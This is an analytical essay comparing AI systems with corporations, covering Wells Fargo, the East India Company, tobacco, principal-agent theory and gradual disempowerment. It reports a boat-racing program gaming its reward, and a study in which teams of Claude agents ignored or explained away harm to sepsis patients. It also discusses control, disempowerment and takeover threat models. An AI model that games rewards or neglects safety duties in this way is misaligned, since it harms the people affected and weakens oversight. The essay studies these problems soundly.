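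Kasparov's win shows that the World team wasn't superhuman at chess. It leaves open whether a group can outplay its own best member, because the best player was on the other side. Testing that would require putting Kasparov on the team and seeing whether it beat him playing alone, over more than one game. The World team's use of chess engines also makes it hard to say how much of its strength was human.

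### The best of many ideas

A simple model shows why adding people helps less with strategy than with aircraft. Suppose that a group needs one good idea. Each member proposes one, and the group uses the best. The quality of a person's idea varies around an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, so about two ideas in three score between 80 and 120. If the ideas are independent, then for *n* people

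expected best = 100 + 20 × *e*ₙ

where *e*ₙ is the average of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). It is about 0.56 for 2 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| People | Expected quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 10,000 | 177 |

The first nine extra people add 31 points, and the last 9,000 add 12. A large group still has a big advantage over one person, who would have an idea worth 165 only about once in 1,700 attempts, while a group of 1,000 can expect one every time. If everyone really had the same ability, such a group would be superhuman at having ideas.

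But the model flatters groups in at least two ways. People in the same organisation have often read the same books and sat in the same meetings, so their ideas tend to be good or bad together. If the correlation between any two people's ideas is ρ, the formula becomes

expected best = 100 + 20 × √(1 − ρ) × *e*ₙ

With ρ = 0.5, a group of 1,000 can expect a best idea of about 146 instead of 165. A little over 50 people with independent ideas would do as well.

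The group also has to recognise the best idea. Suppose that a manager scores each proposal with a random error whose standard deviation is also 20, and picks the highest score. The winner will often be an ordinary idea that the manager overrated. With 1,000 independent ideas, this error alone lowers the expected quality of the chosen idea to about 146. If the ideas are also correlated as before, it falls to about 126, which six or seven independent thinkers could reach with a perfect judge. In this model, a company of 1,000 can lose most of the benefit of its size even if everyone in it is capable.

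Some judging errors aren't random, and in those cases more proposals may not help at all. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a 37th move that expert commentators at first took for a mistake. The program estimated that a human would play it about one time in 10,000. If 10,000 good players had each suggested a move, one of them might have suggested move 37, but the others would probably have voted against it.

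The model also leaves out exceptional people. AISafety.info argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, because Einstein was thinking on a qualitatively higher level. In the model, Einstein's ordinary ideas in physics might have scored 180, above the expected best of the ten thousand. Nobody can run this experiment, and Einstein did get essential help with the mathematics from Marcel Grossmann. Still, the argument is a convincing explanation of why companies compete so hard for a few people.

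A commenter under the AISafety.info article replied that sufficiently clever organisation might let many ordinary minds work together as a greater mind. The model can't rule this out, because its members never talk to one another. Scientists build on each other's results, and Krush's team improved its analysis by having hundreds of people look for flaws in it. This works best where people can check a step they couldn't have thought of themselves, as in chess or mathematics. In corporate strategy, checking a step may take five years and a lot of money, by which time the question has changed.

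### Latency and throughput

Organisations finish large jobs sooner than individuals do, yet Arbital says they have no basic speed advantage over the people in them. The first claim is about throughput, the amount of work completed in a given period, and the second is about latency, the time one decision or task takes from start to finish.

Suppose a company has 1,000 contracts to review and each takes a lawyer two hours. One lawyer would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, while a hundred lawyers would need 20. Throughput rises a hundredfold, but each contract still takes two hours, however many lawyers the company hires. If three managers must then approve each contract in turn, and each manager takes a day to get to it, the latency rises from two hours to more than three days. Companies accept the delay because the approvals catch mistakes, but it makes them slow to react.

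Most projects contain some work that can't be shared out. A project might take one person 100 weeks, with 90 weeks of work that divides perfectly and 10 weeks that must be done in sequence. Ten people would finish it in 10 + 9 = 19 weeks and ninety people in 11, but no number of people could finish it in less than 10. According to AISafety.info, no group of humans, however large, will program an operating system in a minute or play great chess at one second a move.

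Stross's phrase "slow AI" thus describes a company's latency accurately but is misleading about its throughput. A company's reaction time depends on the slowest step it can't skip, and until recently a person nearly always performed that step. The phrase applies less well to a company whose computers act without waiting for people. In 2012, for example, Knight Capital placed orders at superhuman speed but was no better than a human at deciding to stop.

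### The idealised corporation

Arbital concludes that companies are too weak and too different from a superintelligence to be a good guide to one. The commenter on Arbital's entry who doubted that the safety problem depends on full efficiency thought this was a missed opportunity. The commenter wrote that people reason better about AI when they imagine an "idealized corporation" rather than an "idealized human", though neither picture is great. The commenter also considered asking how to align an organisation with people's values about as reasonable as asking how to align an AI with them. In the commenter's view, many answers would apply to both problems, even though the AI problem matters much more.

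The reply in the thread was that the concept of efficiency is important because it separates the systems that matter most from much weaker ones, such as companies, that people are tempted to find equally worrying. That is a fair reason to keep the concept, but tobacco companies did enormous damage without being efficient.

*AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment* goes further than the critic. It calls corporations a "very weak superintelligence" and therefore a real system on which to try out alignment methods. It argues that a method good enough for advanced AI should also let people run a company whose values don't drift. That test seems too demanding, because a method might depend on adjusting an AI's weights or running the same AI thousands of times under controlled conditions, and nobody can do either with a company's employees.

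Thinking of an AI system as a company usually leads to better questions than thinking of it as a very clever person, especially when many AI agents share a job. Someone who imagines a company asks what it is rewarded for increasing, who checks the figures and which department knows what, while someone who imagines a clever person tends to ask whether it will be kind or resentful.

The comparison becomes misleading where companies are limited by having people as parts. Arbital lists several ways an AI could escape those limits. It could think much faster, improve its own methods of thinking, and solve problems that need one large mind instead of many small ones exchanging words. It could also run more copies of itself as it got more computers, and the copies might cooperate perfectly. But if the benefit of numbers comes from choosing the best of many ideas, extra copies may help less, because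 their ideas may be highly correlated. A thousand copies would multiply throughput a thousandfold, but might add little to the quality of the best plan unless someone made them think differently.

Perfect cooperation would also remove a safeguard that people rely on in companies without noticing it. A board that wanted to do something monstrous would need many employees to go along with it, and some would refuse, leak the plan or call the police. Copies of a single AI would probably all refuse or all comply.

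## How have organisations been kept under control, and where did control fail?

Owners and governments control organisations mostly through the people inside them. They inspect managers' work, punish misconduct and use pay to reward managers for serving the right aims. They also depend on employees to refuse or report the worst orders. These controls have often worked, but slowly. The British Parliament needed 85 years to take over the East India Company, staff at the bank Wells Fargo opened fake customer accounts for over a decade, and American courts took half a century to establish that the tobacco companies had deceived the public. Several of these controls would be weaker against an organisation staffed by AI agents.

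### Owners and managers

The principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your interests. You are the principal, and the person acting for you is the agent. Adam Smith described the problem in 1776. He wrote that company directors manage other people's money, so nobody should expect them to watch it as anxiously as partners watch their own.

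The problem grew as companies did. Gardiner Means (1931) observed in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* that fewer and fewer owners of industry also controlled it. He and the lawyer Adolf Berle developed this claim in a famous book the next year. If a company has a hundred thousand small shareholders, none has both the votes and enough reason to supervise its managers.

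According to Cheffins in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, Berle and Means overstated how far control had passed from shareholders to managers. They classed 88 of the 200 largest American companies as controlled by their managers but had direct evidence for only 21. By 1950, though, at least three-quarters of the chief executives and chairmen of large companies owned less than 1% of their company's voting shares. Investment funds and other institutions now hold most shares in public companies, but Cheffins argues that they still usually leave managers alone.

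Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, explained why owners never control managers completely. Owners spend money on monitoring, such as audits and budget limits, and managers may spend money on guarantees of good behaviour. Some bad decisions still get through, and their cost is called the residual loss. Suppose managers waste $100,000 a year. An audit that costs $30,000 and cuts the waste to $40,000 is worth buying, because the total cost falls to $70,000. Spending another $50,000 on checks isn't worthwhile, because it could save at most $40,000, so a sensible owner tolerates some misbehaviour.

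People want companies to do more than serve their owners. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also considers everyone else it affects. The distinction applies to companies too. Better control by shareholders improves direct alignment, but it can make a company more harmful if the company profits by harming others.

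### Rewarding what can be counted

A principal can pay agents for results to get them to serve its interests. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that this can backfire when the principal can measure only some parts of a job, because a strong reward for those parts draws effort away from the rest.

Suppose a bank employee will willingly work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. Some go on selling accounts, which the bank can count, and the others on finding out what customers need, which it can't. Suppose also that neither is any use without the other, so that

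value of the week = $5 × hours of selling × hours of advice

If the employee earns a fixed salary, the manager can ask for 20 hours of selling and 20 hours of advice, and the week is worth 5 × 20 × 20 = $2,000. If the bank adds a bonus for each account, an hour of selling always pays more than an hour of advice, so the employee only sells. Even if the bonus encourages the employee to work 50 hours, the week is worth 5 × 50 × 0 = $0. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in a case like this it is best to pay no bonus.

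Most employees don't respond so completely, and a small bonus may then make sense. If we ignore luck in the measurements, the rule in their model is

best bonus = *B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂

where *B*₁ is the value of an extra hour of measured work, *B*₂ is the value of an extra hour of unmeasured work, and *k* is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. Say an hour of selling is worth $50 and an hour of advice $80. If each extra hour of selling displaces half an hour of advice, the best bonus is 50 − 0.5 × 80 = $10 an hour. If it displaces three-quarters of an hour, the answer is −$10, and the bank shouldn't pay a bonus. An employer who looked only at selling would have offered $50.

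This helps to explain why many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer could measure part of the work. A fast-food franchisee, who owns the restaurant, keeps at least 90% of sales, while the manager of a nearly identical restaurant owned by the chain typically gets no bonus for sales or profit. The franchisee has a reason to look after the restaurant's long-term value, but a manager offered such a bonus might neglect it to raise this month's takings.

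Goodhart's law is a more general warning about proxies. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The measure may have been good beforehand. For example, customers who hold many accounts with one bank probably do like it, but the number of accounts becomes a worse sign of that once the bank pays its staff to increase it.

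### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, regularly told investors how many products the average household bought from it. The figure was about six, and managers wanted eight. Branch staff had sales quotas and could lose their jobs for missing them.

In a 2020 settlement with federal authorities, the bank admitted that between 2002 and 2016 thousands of employees had provided accounts or products without customers' consent or under false pretences. They moved customers' money into new accounts, ordered cards nobody had requested and made up email addresses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, reported in 2016 that customers might not have authorised 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card applications. The bank later reviewed a longer period and raised the total to about 3.5 million.

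The false accounts produced only about $2.4 million in fees, according to the regulator's 2016 figures, or little more than a dollar for each suspect account or application. The bank paid $185 million in penalties that year and $3 billion in 2020. The scheme raised a number that shareholders had been told to care about but lost them a lot of money, so it was a failure of direct alignment as well as a fraud on customers.

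In this case, staff neglected the unmeasured work, as in the two-task example, but they also faked the measured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar case from 1989, in which a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

Many people inside Wells Fargo knew about the improper sales. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for them over five years but kept the quotas, so their replacements had the same reason to cheat. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, later admitted that its examiners had known in January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the sales incentives but had not properly investigated the cause. Wells Fargo abolished the sales goals in October 2016, which is the remedy the two-task model recommends.

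### The East India Company

The East India Company failed its owners too, but it did much greater harm to people who had no say in how it was run. Elizabeth I chartered the company in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, which made it a government as well as a business.

The East India Company's employees in India were paid little and enriched themselves through private trade and gifts from local rulers. A parliamentary committee put the gifts at over £2 million between 1757 and the mid-1760s. The directors could forbid this, but a letter took about six months to reach Calcutta. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is the ability to get one's choice carried out.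 The directors had formal authority, but their employees in Calcutta had most of the real authority.

When famine struck Bengal in 1769–70, the East India Company kept collecting taxes. Warren Hastings, who took charge of Bengal in 1772, reported that the company had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, although he believed a third of the inhabitants had died. Historians dispute his estimate of the deaths.

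Parliament intervened in 1773, when the company needed a £1.4 million loan from the government, and then tightened its control in stages.

| Year | Act | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Regulating Act | Set up a governor-general with a council, and a supreme court in Calcutta; banned gifts; made directors show ministers their correspondence from India |
| 1784 | Pitt's India Act | Gave a government Board of Control power over the company's political and military orders |
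| 1813 | Charter Act | Ended the company's monopoly of trade with India, except in tea |
| 1833 | Charter Act | Ended its trading business and left it to govern |
| 1853 | Government of India Act | Opened civil service posts to competitive examination, so directors could no longer hand them out |
| 1858 | Government of India Act | Transferred its territories, army and powers to the Crown |

Parliament had leverage over the East India Company because the company's charter expired about every 20 years and the company needed Parliament's help. Even so, Parliament's orders often had little effect. The India Act of 1784 declared that conquest in India was against the nation's wishes, but the company's governors conquered much of the country over the next few decades. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, could finish a campaign before London had replied to the news of its start.

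In 1857 much of the company's Bengal army rebelled. The rebels lost, but the revolt led Parliament to abolish the company's government the following year. The acts had made the company serve the British state, but not the people of India, who could vote for neither Parliament nor the company's directors.

### The tobacco industry

The tobacco companies served their shareholders well, so stronger control by owners would not have helped. In December 1953, after research had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the main American companies met in New York and agreed on a joint public-relations campaign. The next month they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put health first and to fund research. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about disease, addiction and passive smoking.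 Her judgment relied heavily on the companies' own documents.

The tobacco industry also influenced the rules it had to follow. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission planned to require packets and advertisements to warn that smoking could cause death. Congress passed a weaker law the next year, after heavy lobbying. The law required packets to say that smoking "may be hazardous", but it also protected the industry by barring the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969 and stopping states from setting stricter rules.

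Philip Morris, the largest tobacco company, later supported giving the Food and Drug Administration some power over tobacco, which Congress did in 2009. In a 2005 study of the company's internal documents, Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone found that it hoped regulation would make it look respectable and improve its position in court. But the law could still be a good one despite the company's motives, and it did give the agency real powers.

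LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, explain why companies so often operate at the limit of what the law allows. If a company could earn more by breaking a rule, its most profitable legal choice is usually to go right up to the limit, so a small mistake in drafting the rule can cause real harm. LaCroix and Bengio treat lobbying as evidence that rules hold back profits, since a company that pays to remove a rule presumably expects to earn more without it. They suggest that broad principles, such as a duty to avoid harm, would work better than detailed rules, because judges can apply an understanding of morality that nobody can write down in full.

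The argument about limits is persuasive, although the theorem behind it covers only a simple class of problems. The case for principles is weaker. In 1954 the tobacco companies publicly accepted a broad duty to protect their customers' health, but this restrained them very little because nobody enforced it.

### The controls and what makes them work

| Control | What it acts on | Example |
|---|---|---|
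| Charter or licence | What a firm may do, and for how long | Parliament changed the East India Company's powers when its charter came up for renewal |
| Liability | The money of firms and managers, and managers' freedom | A regulator fined Wells Fargo's former chief executive $17.5 million and banned him from banking |
| Audit | What owners and regulators know | Wells Fargo's auditor knew of improper sales but judged them too small to affect the accounts |
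| Competition law | Size and market power | The US Supreme Court broke up the American Tobacco Company in 1911 |
| Whistleblowing | Secrecy | A paralegal leaked thousands of pages from the tobacco firm Brown & Williamson in the 1990s |
| Dissolution | The organisation's existence | A 1998 settlement with 46 states closed the tobacco industry's joint research council |

Each control works only on the problem it was designed for. Auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors, and $2.4 million in fees is far too small to mislead investors in a giant bank. Breaking up American Tobacco gave smokers more suppliers to choose from, but the new companies competed by advertising cigarettes more heavily.

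Liability works because managers are people who fear losing their money, reputation and freedom. But courts and regulators have seldom used it fully against individuals. The former head of Wells Fargo's branch network pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation. In 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive, and prosecutors charged none of them with perjury.

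Whistleblowing depends on employees who know what is happening and are willing to risk their jobs. In 2017, almost seven years after Wells Fargo dismissed a manager who had reported suspected fraud, the US Labor Department ordered the bank to pay him $5.4 million. Such a long delay is unlikely to have encouraged many others to report wrongdoing.

Organisations also check each other. A large company may be able to do a superhuman volume of work, but a state has its own lawyers, investigators and economists, and rival companies have a strong incentive to expose its mistakes. Regulators therefore don't have to outwit something much cleverer than themselves. Companies are also slow. The tobacco companies deceived the public for decades, but that gave scientists time to collect evidence and states time to sue.

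None of these conditions is certain to hold for AI agents. A court can fine the company that runs an agent, but it can't deter the agent with the threat of prison. The agent may work much faster than an inspector, and people may not be able to follow its reasoning. The government could use its own AI systems to keep up, but it would then have to know that those systems were reliable. For now, courts can hold the people who build and operate AI agents liable. Korinek and Balwit argue that governments should enforce existing norms on developers and operators, and design new norms that apply directly to AI systems.

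### Contracts and reward functions

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people can't avoid these problems by telling an agent exactly what to do, for the same reasons that nobody can write a complete contract. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Real contracts leave gaps because people can't foresee everything, thinking and drafting cost money, and courts can't verify some facts. An AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, has gaps for similar reasons. In one experiment, OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race.

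People manage well enough with incomplete contracts because they share a background of law and custom. Suppose you hire someone to carry boxes across a room, and the contract says only that you will pay for each box. If a vase turns out to be in the way, the worker walks around it, because they know you would be angry, a court might make them pay for it, and they would feel bad about breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over if that is the quickest route.

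Adding a rule about vases wouldn't solve the general problem. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured people, the worker should probably break the vase to save time. If the vase is sacred to those people, the answer may change again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict what a community would condemn in a particular situation, and to count that against an action, rather than have the community's norms written into them.

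In 2018 it was hard to see how a machine could make such predictions. Today's language models are trained on human writing and can usually explain why someone shouldn't break a vase. Their developers add guidance, such as the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. So the norms now come partly from the public's writing and partly from a company's choices. The worker in the vase example answers to a community and its courts, but a developer decides much of what its model treats as wrong, which raises a question of legitimacy.

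Knowing a norm is also different from acting on it. The tobacco executives knew what the public would condemn, and used that knowledge to decide what to hide. If the worker breaks a norm, they can lose their reputation and feel guilt or shame. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that outside penalties are hard to transfer to an AI, and suggest building in something like guilt or shame, so that the system assigns a loss to any action it expects people to condemn. We need experiments to find out whether training reliably does this.

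### Gradual disempowerment

The controls described so far are deliberate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one that nobody designed, which is that institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep some of them willing to cooperate. This dependence may give people more influence over institutions than voting and consumer choice do, although it is less visible.

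If AI systems replace workers, officials and soldiers, companies and states depend less on people. Competition pushes them to do this, because those that keep people in charge of every decision become slower and more expensive. People's influence then shrinks even if every AI system does what its operator asks. As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

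The usual remedies may move the problem rather than solve it. If AI did most of the work, the state could tax its owners to support everyone else. People would have enough to live on, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the state, as the tobacco industry did. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment. They think it could become irreversible, and even lead to human extinction, without any AI system trying to seize power.

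The East India Company supports part of this argument. It needed Indian soldiers, and when enough of them refused to obey, it lost its rule over India. But it also needed Bengal's farmers, and it kept taxing them through a famine. An institution's need for people protects them only up to a point, and the protection is weakest for those who can't organise or leave. Ordinary staff have limited power too. Wells Fargo could dismiss thousands of branch employees and hire others.

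*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, objects that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to their human owners, who would still decide what to buy. The leaders of states and AI companies would still give the orders. The notes doubt that these few people, with trustworthy AI advisers to warn them, would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves. They conclude that a small elite is much more likely to end up with power than everyone is to lose it, unless the AI systems are misaligned. They also suggest that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

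This is a strong reply to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it does much less to show that the need for staff would still keep organisations under control. If a few hundred owners could run companies, police forces and armies without anyone else's cooperation, there would be no staff to refuse their orders. Most people would be disempowered even though humans were still in charge. People may also fail to use the time that a gradual change gives them, since regulators had years to deal with Wells Fargo and decades to deal with tobacco.

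Another objection, from Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that gradual scenarios describe forces that reinforce one another but leave out the forces that would push back, such as organised opposition and political conflict. People have often resisted new technologies or changed how society used them, and they respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. The East India Company met this kind of opposition from both Parliament and its own soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that strikes, protests and mutinies worked because institutions needed the people involved. Opposition is therefore more likely to succeed if it comes early, while employers and governments still depend on human work.

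### Why teams of AI agents acted less safely

If AI agents replace staff, some of the old control might survive, because developers train agents to refuse harmful requests and to be honest. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that training still works when agents share a job. It compared single agents with teams on tasks in which a safety goal conflicted with a business goal. All the agents were Claude models, and each team used only one model.

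One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of the cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 patients, which would cost at least 27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. Meeting the business goal meant treating at most 14. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose how many cases to miss.

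The basic team had a project manager, who divided the work, and eight programmers, who each built one part. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A model's behaviour when working alone was therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

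The main explanation was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Psychologists have studied it in bystanders at emergencies since the 1960s. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data. When they found that it would harm patients, they more often ignored this, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. On the sepsis task, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. The difference shrank to about 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

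Staying within one's assigned task is often sensible, and an agent that rewrote its colleagues' work whenever it disagreed would also be dangerous. The problem was that nobody was assigned to make the whole program safe.

Many familiar remedies didn't reliably help. The gap remained when agents reviewed one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and when every programmer was told to take personal responsibility for safety. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better, though not with every model. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. The specification seems to have worked differently from the lead, by making agents more cautious in their own parts of the program.

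In 1991, Holmstrom and Milgrom reached a similar conclusion about human jobs, showing mathematically that an employer should make just one person responsible for each task. Their proof is about pay and effort, which don't apply to AI agents in the same way, so it doesn't explain the new result. But the similarity is a reason to try other lessons from organisational design on teams of agents.

The experiments covered only one company's models and a few artificial tasks. They counted the single agent's choice as the right one, although someone might reasonably prefer a different balance between cost and missed cases. They also tested cooperative agents that neglected a duty, which is a milder problem than deliberately working against instructions.

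In further tests, agents wrote proposals for consulting clients, some of whom wanted help with unethical projects such as evading sanctions. The most effective arrangement included an ethics lead who had authority over the team but was outside its normal chain of command. Wells Fargo had lacked this kind of independence, because the risk officer for its branches reported to the executive who ran them and was responsible for meeting the sales targets.

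## Do these precedents show that AI is nothing new?

Almost every notable property of AI in late 2026 has a precedent in a chess engine, a trading program or a large organisation, but none of these systems combined them all. Writers who stress continuity are right that new technologies usually take decades to change an economy, and that people already live with powerful systems whose goals differ from their own. This doesn't show that AI will be equally manageable, because the older systems stayed manageable for reasons that may not apply to it. The main factual dispute is whether AI will soon speed up its own development, and much of the remaining disagreement is about what "normal" means.

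### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for continuity is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

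Their main argument concerns the steps between a discovery and its effects. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step has its own speed limit. In slides on the essay, Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories. Factory owners at first gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around many small motors, and they would have needed to do this even if they had had a better motor.

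Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception. AlphaZero learned the game in hours because a program can simulate chess perfectly and its mistakes do no harm. Self-driving cars also improved by practising, but they took over two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that few real tasks allow as much improvement on human performance as chess does. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

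In the same month, April 2025, a research group called the AI Futures Project had published a very different forecast, the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group said it expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, to begin within two to ten years. A speed limit that holds for present AI might not hold after that. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades may show only how much practice the programs of the time needed. The group also sees no reason why forecasting should be limited to the human level. Professional pundits might have seemed the best possible forecasters in 1980, but researchers later found amateurs who did better, and then teams that did better still.

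The group doubts that outside controls would be enough for very capable AI. Spam filters and good passwords stop ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. Spy services therefore also try to make sure their own staff are loyal, and the equivalent for AI is to align a system as well as restrain it.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that this response mostly didn't address their argument. In their view, human ability grows as people acquire better tools, including AI, so it isn't fixed by biology. They therefore think AI should be compared with people who use AI. They also argued that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology, where a better design can't remove them.

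This reply works well for hospitals, farms and courts, but less well for AI companies, which face few regulations, know the technology better than anyone and can use a new model the day it is ready. Self-improvement would begin at these companies, where the obstacles to adoption are lowest.

Narayanan seems to have partly conceded this point. In an earlier interview with O'Reilly, he said that even recursive self-improvement would not be an exception to the usual patterns. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, he called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

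### AI as a social technology

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare AI with markets and bureaucracies instead of electricity. Their 2025 *Science* paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argues that large models are a new way for people to use information that other people have gathered, rather than agents in the making.

A market price similarly condenses a great deal of knowledge into one number and discards the details. If frost destroys part of a coffee crop, the price rises and buyers cut back, although most of them never hear about the frost. A language model condenses an enormous body of writing, so someone who asks it for a job application letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

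Such summaries are useful but can hide a problem. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks watched a few key indicators and paid little attention to the instability building in the housing market. Language models have a related weakness, as they tend to be least accurate about situations that were rare in their training data.

Summaries also shift power. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, give an example from nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders summarised the quality of grain by sorting it into a few broad grades, so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners then mixed poor grain with just enough good grain to sell the whole batch at the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a scheme that looked technical.

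Farrell and Shalizi add that people have long mistaken bureaucracies, nations and markets for beings with intentions. Phrases like Stross's "slow AI" may encourage this mistake.

The comparison with markets fits a chatbot better than an AI agent, which, unlike a price, can log in to a computer or send an email. Farrell and Shalizi point out that language models are not optimisers, since only the training process adjusts them to score well. But a developer can build a program that prompts a model for the next action, carries it out, feeds the result back to the model and repeats this for hours. Such a program acts on the world whether or not the model inside it counts as an agent, and its owner has to deal with the consequences.

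Neither paper treats continuity as a reason to worry less about AI. Farrell and colleagues note that people had to fight for the new institutions that tempered earlier social technologies, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. They also accept that future AI systems might be more like intelligent agents. Farrell and Shalizi write that AI is obviously "not just one of the social technologies of the past".

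### Corporations as a counterexample

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts uses an older system, the corporation, in a more limited and more careful way. Grace takes the usual argument that AI threatens humanity's existence and replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they have far more ability and resources than an individual. The argument therefore implies that they will take control of the future and ruin it. Few people expect that, although corporations do cause serious problems, so something must be missing from the argument.

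Corporations are a counterexample to the claim that any powerful system with the wrong goals must bring disaster, but they don't show whether AI would. In the same way, a bird is a counterexample to the claim that nothing heavier than air can fly, but it doesn't show that a particular machine will fly.

Grace suggests that the missing premise might be that corporations are safe because they consist of people who can rein them in, because they aren't clever enough, or because they don't pursue their goals consistently enough. Anyone defending the argument about AI has to state such a premise and show that AI differs from corporations in that respect. Arbital in effect attempts this by listing differences between corporations and superintelligences, including speed, copying and self-improvement. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment relies on corporations having human staff,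 which AI systems lack.

Grace also doubts that an AI somewhat cleverer than any person would quickly overpower humanity, because human power comes mostly from societies. Building the atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace acknowledges that this argument is much weaker for a very large number of AI systems working together than for a single one. Overall, Grace concluded in 2022 that the risk to humanity's existence was a reasonable concern, but not overwhelmingly likely.

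### What an analogy can prove

In 2018, Scott Alexander, who later helped to write *AI 2027*, objected to Chiang's suggestion that technology billionaires' fears about AI are really fears about their own companies. He argued in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* that a metaphor isn't evidence. Calling the Pentagon's budget a black hole, for example, gives astronomers no reason to doubt that black holes exist.

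Alexander argued that the real likeness between companies and AI makes Chiang's conclusion even stranger. Fusion power plants would work on the same principle as stars, but nobody concludes that stars are "the real fusion power plants" and that engineers will therefore never build a fusion plant. If companies do harm by pursuing a target too hard, and AI would do the same, the likeness is a reason to worry about AI.

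Alexander also warned that anyone who looks for resemblances will find them. He joked that Watson and Crick described DNA as a double helix because they were projecting their own closely intertwined partnership onto it.

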